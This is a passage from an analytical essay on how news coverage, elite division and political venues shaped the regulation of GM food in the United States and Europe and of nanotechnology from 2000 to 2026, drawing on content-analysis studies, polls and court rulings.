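American farmers began planting GM soya and maize on a large scale in 1996, the year the first cargoes reached Europe. About five years later, GM varieties made up roughly two-thirds of American soya, and most processed foods contained GM ingredients. Companies did not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling these foods, and no federal rule required them to label the foods until 2022. American newspapers also used alarming language about the crops, so tone alone cannot easily explain why Europe stopped approving them and the United States did not.

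### Judging the product

In 1975, before most of the public had heard of genetic engineering, scientists meeting in Asilomar, California, asked the National Institutes of Health to supervise their experiments, partly because they feared that Congress would legislate. By the early 1980s companies wanted to test altered organisms outdoors, and their plans led to lawsuits and local protests. The Reagan administration responded in 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) attributes the Framework to a preference for deregulation and, again, to fear that Congress would pass a special law.

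Three agencies divided the regulation of GM crops and food, using laws they already enforced. As the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's SECURE Rule to Regulate Agricultural Biotechnology* explains, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those that engineered plants produce, and the FDA regulates the safety of food. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees engineered plants through its plant health service. Officials were to assess the risks of the finished product, however it was made. They would therefore ask the same questions about a tomato engineered to ripen slowly as about one bred to ripen slowly. The EU's 1990 directive, by contrast, applied to organisms because they had been genetically modified.

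The FDA adopted this approach for food in 1992. Companies could consult the agency before selling a GM food but did not need its approval unless they had added something that differed substantially from what people already ate. The FDA also decided that social and economic effects were not grounds for refusing approval or requiring a label. On that basis, it approved a growth hormone for dairy cows in 1993 without requiring a label on milk from treated cows, as critics had wanted. The slow-ripening Flavr Savr tomato followed in 1994, also without a compulsory label.

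How a plant was modified still mattered at USDA, whose rules depended largely on whether the developer had used a plant pest, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation*. Many developers did, because a common way to insert genes uses a bacterium that causes plant disease. A company that used another method could sometimes avoid USDA's review.

### Risks and benefits in the newspapers

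If hostile coverage led to strict rules, British newspapers should have been much harsher about GM crops than American ones. In *Mass media framing of biotechnology news*, Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues (2007) compared the London *Times* and *Sunday Times* with the *Washington Post* from 1990 to 2001. They collected 1,251 articles on farm biotechnology and 750 on three medical uses (human cloning, gene therapy and transplants from animals to people).

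Two people first coded 127 articles by hand. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.73 to 0.91. The team then built dictionaries of words and phrases for a computer to count, and refined them until the terms had the intended meaning at least 80 per cent of the time. The team counted benefits of any kind, from cheaper food to less pesticide, but counted risks only if the language was catastrophic, such as "Pandora's box", or recalled a memorable disaster, such as Chernobyl or mad cow disease.

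The last column of the table applies the tone index to the number of terms, not articles.

| Subject | Newspaper | Benefit terms | Dread-risk terms | Tone index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm biotechnology, all | *Washington Post* | 574 | 670 | −0.08 |
| Farm biotechnology, all | London *Times* | 621 | 598 | +0.02 |
| Food safety only | *Washington Post* | 429 | 426 | 0.00 |
| Food safety only | London *Times* | 505 | 317 | +0.23 |
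| Environment only | *Washington Post* | 145 | 244 | −0.25 |
| Environment only | London *Times* | 116 | 281 | −0.42 |
| Medical uses | *Washington Post* | 1,445 | 728 | +0.33 |
| Medical uses | London *Times* | 1,253 | 309 | +0.60 |

Overall, the American newspaper was slightly more negative about farm biotechnology than the British one. The environment was the only topic on which risks clearly outnumbered benefits in both papers. Marks and colleagues' description of the farming coverage as negative is truer in comparison with medicine than in absolute terms. Their method probably understates the negative coverage, since it leaves out risks that reporters described in mild language.

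Neither newspaper reliably represents its country's press. Marks and colleagues had found elsewhere that the *Post* was more negative about GM crops than other American newspapers. The *Times* was one of the three British newspapers that Durant and Lindsey did not class as campaigning, so a sample that included the *Daily Mail* would probably have been more negative. The same research team also studied a wider group of newspapers. *A Content Analysis of Source-Message Heterogeneity in Mass Media Coverage of Agrobiotechnology* (Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and Zakharova, 2001) names the *Post*, the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Times*. A university announcement on Newswise describes coverage in two British and three American dailies over 12 years. It reports that newspapers in both countries stressed environmental risks over benefits, and that the British ones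 were more negative on balance. *Media Coverage Of Agrobiotechnology* (Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, 2003) also found the British press more negative.

The British press was therefore probably somewhat more hostile, but American readers also read more about environmental dangers than environmental benefits. The difference in volume was clearer, with the *Times* publishing far more articles on farm biotechnology than the *Post* in 1999 and 2000. In 1999 the ratio of articles on farming to articles on the three medical uses was about four to one in the *Times* and two to one in the *Post*.

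### Science and business pages

Nisbet and Huge analysed 767 news and opinion articles about plant biotechnology in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004, including where in the newspaper each article appeared and who wrote it. They scored each article on nine frames, giving 0 if the frame was absent, 1 if it was present and 2 if it dominated or appeared in the opening. Technical frames included regulation and market prospects, and dramatic ones included ethics, political conflict and scientific uncertainty.

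They add to Baumgartner and Jones's account of venues by considering which reporters cover each one. Science and business reporters cover decisions by agencies such as the FDA and EPA, usually without much drama. When an issue moves to Congress or the White House, political reporters start writing about who is winning. Newspapers employ more political reporters and give them more space, so the volume of coverage can rise quickly.

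Decisions about plant biotechnology in the United States mostly stayed with the regulatory agencies. The two newspapers together published only 33 articles about it from 1995 to 1997, when the main GM crops reached American fields. In the peak year of 2000 they published 155, about as many as on food poisoning and far fewer than the 403 on nuclear energy. Only eight articles that year made the front page. Political and general reporters wrote 1.4 per cent of all items in 1998–99, and business reporters wrote a quarter. Political journalists had a much larger part in the British coverage of early 1999.

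Stem cell research attracted much more political coverage in the United States than plant biotechnology did. In 2001 the two newspapers published nearly 500 articles on stem cell research in eight months, and political and general reporters wrote a quarter of the coverage. The political conflict frame averaged 1.02 in those articles, while its average for plant biotechnology never exceeded 0.63 in the six periods that Nisbet and Huge compared.

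Nisbet and Huge conclude that light coverage helped industry and scientists keep the decisions of 1986 and the early 1990s within a small group. The dates fit, but the coverage was far from reassuring. Scientific uncertainty averaged 1.17 in 1980–87, the highest of any period, and the government still chose light regulation. The way policy was made may also have limited the coverage, as the indexing theory would predict. Political reporters had little to cover while agencies decided quietly and few leaders in either party objected.

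Crawley (2005), in *Framing the Genetic Engineering Debate*, analysed 860 articles from the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, published in Monsanto's home city, and 296 from four newspapers in Northern California. Some of these newspapers carried views opposed to genetic engineering, perhaps more often than national news did. Local opposition could sometimes change local law. In March 2004 voters in Mendocino County, in Northern California, banned the growing of GM crops, but this did not affect the federal rules.

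### The monarch butterfly and StarLink

In May 1999 the journal *Nature* published a laboratory study in which John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University fed monarch butterfly caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with pollen from maize that produced its own insecticide. Nearly half the caterpillars died within four days. The monarch is familiar and popular in North America, and the story spread around the world. Environmental groups that had paid little attention to GM crops began to campaign on them.

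Marks and colleagues compared monthly coverage of the monarch study and other events with the balance of risk and benefit terms. Coverage of the monarch study coincided with more risk language in both countries, and no other event had the same effect in both. This result is partly circular, because an article about poisoned butterflies is bound to contain risk language. Regulators treated the study's finding as a technical question. Further studies in 2001 found that caterpillars in the field rarely encountered enough pollen to harm them, and the EPA renewed its approval of most of the maize.

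StarLink was a more serious regulatory failure. The EPA had approved this GM maize only for animal feed, because it contained a protein that might cause allergies in people. Larry Bohlen, an environmentalist, suspected that handlers had mixed it with maize for human food. A coalition called Genetically Engineered Food Alert sponsored laboratory tests that found traces of StarLink in taco shells. Bohlen then searched a newspaper database for a receptive reporter and chose Marc Kaufman of the *Washington Post*. Kaufman checked the claim with government scientists, and the *Post* published the story on 18 September 2000. Kraft recalled the shells four days later, and other companies followed.

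The recall drew more press attention than GM food had ever received in the United States. Aventis, StarLink's developer, faced losses of about $100 million and dismissed three senior executives from its crop division. The EPA stopped approving GM crops for animal feed alone. But Congress did not pass a new law, and the FDA still did not require approval before sale. Representative Dennis Kucinich introduced bills for labelling and stricter testing every year until 2005, and all of them failed.

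Europe adopted its 1999 moratorium without an event comparable to StarLink, so the severity of the trigger event does not explain the difference in rules. Timing may have contributed, because the recalls came weeks before a presidential election and the disputed count in Florida then filled the news. Nisbet and Huge also cite polls showing that StarLink had little or no effect on public attention. American opponents also had a harder task, because they needed to win a majority in both houses of Congress or persuade the agencies to change their position, while five European governments could hold up approvals without passing a law.

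Companies sometimes responded to the controversy when the government did not. In 2000 McDonald's told its potato suppliers to avoid GM varieties, and Monsanto stopped selling its GM potato the following year. It was harder for critics to drive GM soya and maize off the market, because most of these crops went into animal feed or processed ingredients that shoppers did not recognise.

### Opinion without party sides

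Americans' doubts about GM food have not followed party lines. In a 2014 survey, Pew Research Center found no statistically significant difference between the parties, or between liberals and conservatives, on whether GM food was safe to eat. FoodNavigator-USA's *The GMO debate is hugely polarizing* reports that in 2016, 39 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats told Pew that GM food was worse for people's health than other food.

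Opinion then became more negative. Courthouse News reports that the share of all adults who thought GM food was worse for health rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 49 per cent in 2018, but only from 37 to 38 per cent among people with high scientific knowledge. The share of all adults was 51 per cent in October 2019, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020). Pew completed its 2016 survey in June, a month before the federal labelling law passed, so the later rise in concern cannot have caused the law.

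Leaders of both parties had defended the crops. The Reagan administration wrote the Framework, the Clinton administration approved most of the early products, and in 2003 President George W. Bush urged European governments to end their opposition. Voters therefore heard few political leaders treat the crops as a party issue. Recent polls on pesticides and food additives also show little division between the parties, even though Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary in a Republican administration, has campaigned on both. In an April 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 70 per cent of Republicans and 69 per cent of Democrats favoured banning glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto's soya can survive. In a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 31 per cent of voters trusted Democrats more to handle the safety of food additives and pesticides, 27 per cent trusted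 Republicans more and 31 per cent trusted neither.

### State labels and the 2016 law

Campaigners who had failed at the federal level turned to the states. In 2012 Californians rejected Proposition 37, a ballot measure to require labels on GM food, by about 51 to 49 per cent, after opponents outspent supporters by roughly five to one. Voters in Washington State narrowly rejected a similar measure in 2013, and in 2014 Oregon's measure failed by fewer than a thousand votes. Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws that would take effect only if enough other states joined them. Vermont's law, signed in May 2014, had no such condition and would apply from 1 July 2016.

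Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, but national food companies could not easily print separate packages for it. Their trade association sued, and in April 2015 a judge refused to suspend the law. The industry also asked Congress for preemption, in which a federal law cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. Some AI companies have since sought preemption of state AI laws. In July 2015 the House passed a bill that would have blocked state labelling laws and left labelling voluntary, but a similar proposal failed in the Senate in March 2016. Several large companies then announced that they would label their products nationwide.

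Senators Pat Roberts, a Republican, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, negotiated a compromise in which companies accepted compulsory disclosure and the states lost the power to set their own rules. The Senate passed it by 63 votes to 30 and the House by 306 to 117. President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. News coverage may have helped the state campaigns recruit supporters, but Vermont's deadline better explains when Congress acted. Like Austria and Luxembourg in the EU, Vermont had much more influence than its size would suggest.

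The federal law left important details to USDA. Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025) explains that Congress directed the department to create a national standard for disclosing "bioengineered" food. USDA issued the rule in 2018, and companies had to comply from 1 January 2022, according to Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025). Companies could use a QR code or a text message service instead of printed words. Foods such as refined oils and sugar needed no disclosure if tests could not detect the modified DNA, although the EU required labels on such products.

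### Back to court

A coalition including the grocery chain Natural Grocers and the Center for Food Safety sued USDA in 2020. On 31 October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that USDA was wrong to exclude food merely because tests could not detect modified material. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* reports that the judges also rejected the QR code and text message options but let USDA keep the word "bioengineered", which critics considered unfamiliar to shoppers.

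A lower court cancelled the exclusion and both digital options on 3 August 2026, with effect from 1 January 2028. USDA had asked for another year (Haynes Boone, *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes*, 2026). More foods with highly refined ingredients could carry GMO labels as a result (Zimmerman, *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, 2026). The ruling leaves preemption in place, so states still cannot require stricter labels while USDA rewrites the rule.

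Another lawsuit changed how USDA regulates the crops themselves. The department's 2020 SECURE rule exempted some engineered plants that conventional breeding could have produced. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down, which restored the earlier regulations. USDA was still using them as of March 2026 and planned to issue an interim rule later that year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In May USDA asked the public for ideas about a longer-term replacement.

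## Nanotechnology, 2000 to 2026

In the early 2000s many scientists and officials feared that nanotechnology would cause a public dispute like the one over GM food. A frightening story about it was circulating, a member of the royal family had criticized it, and companies were already selling products whose safety few people had studied. That dispute never happened, but governments in Europe and the United States adopted rules anyway. The rules were milder than the EU's GM moratorium, and most required companies to give information about their products.

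Nanotechnology usually means making or using structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across. A human hair is about 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to the EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Materials this small can be stronger or more chemically reactive than the same substance in larger pieces. Nanoscale silver kills bacteria, and sunscreens containing nanoparticles are transparent on the skin. The same properties might make some particles harmful to inhale.

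### Grey goo

The most alarming idea about nanotechnology had little to do with sunscreen. In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would put molecules in place one by one and could therefore build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine needed 1,000 seconds to make a copy, their number would double every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is long enough for 36 doublings:

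2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion machines

With unlimited raw material, Drexler calculated, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This outcome became known as grey goo.

The idea reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine. Joy argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might build them without rare materials. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. President Clinton had announced a large federal programme to fund nanotechnology three months earlier.

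Some chemists thought the machines were impossible. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms, and so would be too fat to fit around a single molecule and too sticky to let go of it. Drexler replied that living cells already build complicated molecules without such fingers. The two published a long exchange in 2003 but did not settle the question.

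The argument mattered less and less because companies and funding agencies concentrated on new materials, coatings and electronics, which could not reproduce. Thompson (2011), in *News about Nanotechnology*, describes Drexler as a polarising figure who failed to make assemblers the accepted meaning of "nanotechnology". In 2004 Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines.

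Pictures of nanorobots in newspapers and science magazines changed over the same years. *Risk Perception of Nanotechnology* (Zimmer, Hertel and Böl, 2010) cites research by Lösch that divides the pictures into three phases. Until mid-2000 they mostly showed machines of the future. For the next year and a half the robots appeared as a threat to markets, and from 2002 they served mainly as metaphors.

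### Avoiding another GM dispute

In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. That April, British newspapers reported that the Prince of Wales, already a prominent critic of GM food, was worried about grey goo. The prince later denied believing in it, but warned that nanotechnology might bring unexpected harm, like that from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

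The British government responded quickly, asking the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in June 2003 to study the subject. Their report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future, and it rejected a moratorium. But it recommended that regulators treat a chemical in the form of loose nanoparticles as a new substance, that ingredient lists identify these particles, and that an independent scientific committee assess them before companies put them in products such as cosmetics. These were ordinary questions of chemical safety, which governments already had laws and experts to deal with.

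Other governments tried to deal with public concern before a dispute began. A law that President George W. Bush signed in December 2003 required American officials to fund research on nanotechnology's effects on society and to consult the public, for instance through citizens' panels. In 2006 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment held a consumer conference, and the environment ministry began a dialogue between companies, scientists and campaign groups.

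These exercises probably do not explain the calm that followed, because they involved few people and most of the public had never heard of nanotechnology. Robin Williams, a University of Edinburgh researcher interviewed by Chemistry World, saw little evidence that involving the public early makes a technology more acceptable. Williams also doubted that earlier cases such as GM food are much of a guide, because early ideas about a technology often differ greatly from its actual effects.

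In late March 2006 Germany had what looked like a trigger event, when about 100 people reported breathing problems after using a bathroom sealant called Magic Nano. Six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The manufacturer recalled the spray within days, and the ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium. Tests then showed that Magic Nano contained no nanoparticles. Press interest did not last. Zimmer and colleagues found that nine leading German newspapers and magazines published 1,696 articles on nanotechnology between 2000 and 2007. Coverage peaked at 248 articles in 2004, two years before the recall, and had fallen to 170 by 2007.

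### Little coverage, most of it friendly

American newspapers published even less. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* reports a 2004 survey by the media analyst Andrew Laing. American and Canadian news outlets in the survey carried, on average, slightly more than one substantial item a month on nanotechnology. The 12 American publications averaged eight items a month on stem cell research. More than half of the American items on nanotechnology appeared in the business pages. About 71 per cent of them mentioned a benefit and 24 per cent mentioned a risk, most often the risk of losing money on an investment.

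Sharon Friedman of Lehigh University searched for articles from 2000 to 2004 about the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology, and found 71 in American newspapers and wire services and 50 in British ones. The articles were balanced overall, but 48 per cent of the American headlines were negative and 23 per cent positive, compared with 44 and 14 per cent of the British ones. The tone index for headlines was therefore −0.25 in the United States and −0.30 in Britain. The British figures, at about ten articles a year, almost exactly match the invented case of little coverage. Headlines on articles about risk tend to be negative, so these figures are weak evidence of the tone of nanotechnology coverage as a whole.

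*A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology* (Friedman and Egolf, 2011) extended the search to 2009 and added risks to society, such as loss of privacy. It covered 20 American newspapers, nine British ones and two wire services, and found an average of 36.7 risk articles a year "for both countries". Chemistry World reported this as 37 in each country, but the figure is almost certainly for the two combined. Separate averages of 36.7 would add up to about 734 articles over the decade. Only 121 articles on health and environmental risks had appeared in the first five years, so reaching that total would have taken more than 120 a year in the next five.

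Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News* counted 57 American stories about the risks of nanotechnology in 2006, up 58 per cent from 36 in 2005. But overall American coverage of nanotechnology also grew by about 50 per cent in 2006, according to Technology Law Source's *New survey shows increase in 2006 newspaper/wire coverage of alleged nano* (2007). Risk stories therefore hardly increased as a share of the total.

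The main narratives in the risk articles over the decade were about runaway technology, scientific studies and regulation. Scientists and engineers were the main sources in both countries, whereas political reporters had written much of the British news about GM food in 1999.

Studies of nanotechnology coverage in general found it mostly favourable. *Technophobia towards emerging technologies* (Metag and Marcinkowski, 2014) examined German, Swiss and Austrian print media from 2000 to 2009 to test the claim that journalists are biased against new technology. It found very positive coverage with hardly any criticism, and concluded that the media were promoting the technology. Thompson found similar coverage in 759 articles from the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*. The German-speaking countries are an especially useful comparison because German and Austrian opposition to GM crops had been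 strong. If journalists there had a general dislike of new technology, it should have appeared in their reporting on nanotechnology too.

Friedman offers several reasons for the favourable tone. Governments, universities and companies issued an overwhelming number of positive press releases, few accidents occurred, and most scientists were balanced or enthusiastic. American newspapers had also laid off many science writers, and the remaining reporters could rewrite a press release much faster than they could investigate a risk. This fits the indexing theory, since journalists had little disagreement among experts or politicians to report.

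Reported deaths did not change the pattern. In 2009 a medical journal published a study of seven Chinese factory workers with severe lung damage, two of whom had died. The researchers suspected nanoparticles in the fumes the workers had breathed, though other scientists thought poor ventilation and other chemicals could have caused the damage. *News coverage of controversial emerging technologies* (Anderson, Brossard and Scheufele, 2012) found that English-language print media almost entirely ignored the study, while online media gave it more attention. A first report of deaths would normally be news, but this one, like the Fermi reactor accident of 1966, came when journalists mostly wrote about the technology as progress.

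### An experiment with balanced information

In early polls, people who had heard of nanotechnology mostly liked it, which suggested that it would become more popular as more people learned about it. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues doubted that prediction and ran an experiment, published as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). The working paper *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) gives fuller results.

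In December 2006, 1,862 American adults took an online survey. Everyone read a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 1,500 people then went straight to the questions, while about 350 first read two more paragraphs, in random order. One listed possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new medical treatments. The other listed possible risks, including harm from some nanomaterials to the environment and to people who breathed them in, and threats to privacy and national security from invisible monitoring devices.

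Kahan and colleagues also measured people's cultural outlook with two questionnaires. One separated "hierarchs", who are comfortable with rank and authority, from egalitarians. The other separated individualists, who want people and markets left alone, from communitarians, who put more weight on shared interests. According to the theory of cultural cognition, people more easily believe that an activity is safe if they admire it. Individualists therefore tend to dismiss risks that would justify restricting business, while egalitarians, who associate industry with inequality, tend to take them seriously.

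Participants rated nanotechnology from 1, if they thought its risks greatly outweighed its benefits, to 4, if they thought the reverse.

| Group | Average without information | Average with information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
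| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 | +0.05 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

The overall average hardly changed, but groups that gave similar answers without the information gave different ones after reading it. Egalitarian communitarians rated nanotechnology 0.08 points higher than hierarchical individualists among people who had not read the information, and 0.24 points lower among those who had.

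The experiment also helps explain the polls. In the group given no information, about 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Of these, 47 per cent expected more benefit than risk and 40 per cent expected more risk. Among those who had heard more, 81 per cent expected more benefit. But they were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease, nuclear power and GM food, and reading about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused that. Kahan and colleagues conclude that some other trait, probably an individualist outlook, made people both curious about nanotechnology and relaxed about risk.

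The effect is small. The gap between the two most opposed groups changed by 0.32 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. The information group had only about 350 people, so each of the four cultural types had fewer than 100 members on average. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the direction the researchers expect. The difference between Republicans and Democrats was not significant even after they had read the information.

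In *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, the same team of Kahan, Slovic and colleagues obtained a similar result with about 1,600 American adults. They attributed the arguments to speakers who appeared to hold particular values. People again divided by outlook, and they divided further when the argument they were inclined to accept came from a speaker who seemed to share their values. The division disappeared when the speakers' values had no consistent connection with the positions they argued. This supports the original finding, although a test by an independent team would be more convincing. In surveys from the period, the public was more undecided than divided. When Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 of these surveys in 2009, people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the opposite by three to one, and about 44 per cent were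 unsure.

### Why the division did not spread

The second experiment suggests one reason why Americans did not split over nanotechnology in public life. Opposing sides need recognisable spokespeople, and nanotechnology had hardly any. A Democratic president had started the federal research programme and a Republican one had signed the law that made it permanent, so political leaders gave voters no opposing cues. Because there was so little coverage, most Americans also never read the kind of information that had divided people in the experiment.

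Nanotechnology products were harder to campaign against than GM soya. Hundreds of firms made nanomaterials, which went into tennis rackets, computer chips, clothes and face creams, often with "nano" on the packet as a selling point. Customers could see what each product was for and choose a different one. Someone who distrusted nanoparticles in sunscreen had no particular reason to oppose them in a computer.

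These explanations are hard to separate. Politicians who see no dispute have no reason to take sides, and reporters write less when politicians agree. Friedman warned in 2005 that a serious accident with a popular product might change all of this at once, but that has not happened in the two decades since.

### Rules without a public dispute

Governments adopted most of their nanotechnology rules after the grey goo scare had faded.

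| Rule | Adopted | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinance in Berkeley, California | 2006 | Businesses report the nanoparticles they make or use and how they handle them safely |
| EU cosmetics regulation | 2009 | Labels show "nano" after the ingredient, and companies notify the Commission six months before sale |
| EU food information regulation | 2011 | Labels show "nano" after engineered nanomaterials in the ingredient list |
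| EPA reporting rule | 2017 | Companies report once on nanoscale chemicals they make or process |
| Amendments to REACH, the EU's main chemicals law | 2018 | Companies supply safety information on the nanoscale forms of chemicals they register |

Expert advice and good timing explain the European rules better than press coverage does. The cosmetics regulation closely resembles the Royal Society's proposal from five years earlier. The EU was already rewriting its laws on cosmetics and food labels, so members of the European Parliament only had to add clauses about nanomaterials to bills that were going to pass anyway. In April 2009, after work led by the Swedish Green Carl Schlyter, the Parliament also rejected the Commission's view that existing laws were adequate. The later REACH amendments changed only the law's technical annexes, and few people outside the chemical industry noticed.

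Hostile coverage may still have influenced the nanotechnology rules indirectly, through the press campaigns of 1999 against GM food, which barely mentioned nanotechnology. Officials and companies remembered the GM dispute, in which labelling had been one of the main issues, and wanted to avoid another. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if officials had simply listened to toxicologists.

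Europe's strictest measure was a ban on titanium dioxide, a white food colouring in which up to half of the particles can be nanoscale. Campaign groups in France had opposed the colouring for years, and France suspended its use in food from 2020. In 2021 the EU's food safety agency said it could no longer rule out that the colouring damages DNA, and the EU banned it in food in 2022. The ban covers particles of all sizes.

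Berkeley, California, adopted the first nanotechnology rule in the United States. City officials wanted to know how local laboratories were handling nanoparticles, so the council added the particles to its existing rules on hazardous materials. Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered a similar ordinance but decided against it in 2008.

The EPA first asked companies to volunteer information about nanomaterials, in a programme that ran from 2008 to 2009, but most nanomaterials on the market went unreported. It proposed a compulsory reporting rule in 2015 and finished it in January 2017, days before President Obama left office. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2017) attributes the slow progress to opposition "at every step" from industry and other parts of the federal government. But the EPA refused some of industry's requests and dropped its proposed exemptions for nanoscale clays and zinc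 oxide. The new Trump administration postponed the rule by three months, to 14 August 2017, but did not repeal it.

### What remained in 2026

The American reporting rule survived, but it has produced little information. By May 2025 the EPA had received 90 notifications, only one of them in the previous year (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*). The rule exempts materials without new or unusual properties and those that companies have already reported as new chemicals.

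An older procedure has had more effect. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical, and the agency has reviewed almost 300 such notices for nanoscale materials since 2005. It often allows production only under conditions such as protective equipment for workers and no releases into rivers or lakes. The notice requirement applies to all new chemicals, so it never depended on public concern about nanotechnology.

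In July 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish the requirement to notify it about nanomaterials in cosmetics, as part of a wider effort to reduce costs for the chemical industry. The Parliament's environment committee and governments in the Council opposed this. National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026) reports that conservative, liberal and socialist groups on the committee backed the same text. It describes the bill as the only simplification bill so far that governments and the main parliamentary groups had strongly resisted. But most of the argument was about substances that can cause cancer or harm fertility, so the nanomaterials rule may have survived partly because it was in the same bill.

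The two institutions reached a compromise in June 2026. Companies must still notify the Commission before they sell a cosmetic containing nanomaterials, but they no longer have to do so six months ahead, according to the European Parliament's *Chemicals*. Officials will therefore have less time to ask scientists about a product before it reaches the shops. Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026) reports that the Parliament adopted the law on 22 October by 477 votes to 59, with 41 abstentions. Ministers approved it in November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

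## What the three technologies show together

Germany closed all its nuclear reactors after hostile news coverage, while nanotechnology faced little more than labelling and paperwork requirements after friendly coverage. Those two cases alone suggest that tone was decisive, so the table below sets them beside the others. Germany and France have separate rows because their nuclear policies went in opposite directions. The venues column counts only institutions that could hold up the technology itself.

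| Technology and place | Tone | Volume | Trigger event | Elite division | Venues able to block | Industry | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, United States | Hostile from about 1970 | High | No major one before the first restrictions | Experts and officials, but not parties | Many: courts, regulator, states | Strong until demand slowed | Stricter licensing, state limits on new plants |
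| Nuclear, Germany | Hostile from 1974 | Very high after accidents | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Parties, from 1986 | Several: states and courts | Strong | All reactors closed |
| Nuclear, France | Mixed | High after accidents, but mostly about other countries | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Little among major parties before 1988 | Few | Strong and state-owned | Reactors kept |
| GM food, EU | Hostile in much of the British press, unclear elsewhere | High in Britain | BSE, which involved a different food | Governments against one another | Many: 15 governments | Divided, with supermarkets withdrawing | Approvals halted, then labelling and tracing |
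| GM food, United States | Mixed, but negative on the environment | Modest | StarLink | Little | Few until states acted | Strong | No compulsory FDA approval, disclosure from 2022 |
| Nanotechnology, United States | Mostly favourable | Very low | None | Little | Few | Hundreds of scattered firms | One-off reporting, conditions on some new materials |
| Nanotechnology, EU | Mostly favourable | Low | A false alarm over a spray | Little | Few | Hundreds of scattered firms | Labels and notification |

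### Was hostile coverage needed, and was it enough?

A rule counts as strict here if it stopped new plants or products, or closed existing ones. By that definition, the United States and Germany had strict rules for nuclear power, and the EU had them for GM food. If strict rules require hostile coverage, all three cases should have had it. American magazines and German newspapers clearly turned against nuclear power. The evidence on GM food is less certain, because the most detailed study of newspapers from the spring of 1999 covers Britain, which was not one of the five governments that demanded the halt to approvals.

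Two cases outside the table suggest that governments can take strict measures without a hostile press. Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, although its media had at first largely repeated official statements about radiation. The EU banned titanium dioxide in food in 2022 on the advice of its food safety agency, long after the scare about grey goo had faded.

Hostile coverage was not enough by itself to produce strict rules either, as Britain best shows. Its newspapers campaigned against GM food in 1999 and were about as negative as Germany's on nuclear risks in 2011, but its government supported neither a suspension of GM approvals nor a nuclear exit. American newspapers also stressed the environmental dangers of GM crops, and no strict rule followed.

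Hostile coverage could still make strict rules more likely, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. The table is consistent with this weaker claim, but also with several others.

### Parties and other sources of opposition

Division between parties explains the contrast between Germany and France well, because German voters who opposed reactors had major parties on their side and French ones had almost none. It is less useful for explaining the American restrictions on nuclear power, since politicians did not split neatly along party lines over the federal changes of the 1970s.

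Party division also leaves much of the opposition to GM food unexplained. Three of the five governments that demanded a suspension of approvals included no Greens. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients while the governing party still defended them. In the United States, Vermont's labelling law forced Congress to act on a question that had never divided Republicans and Democrats.

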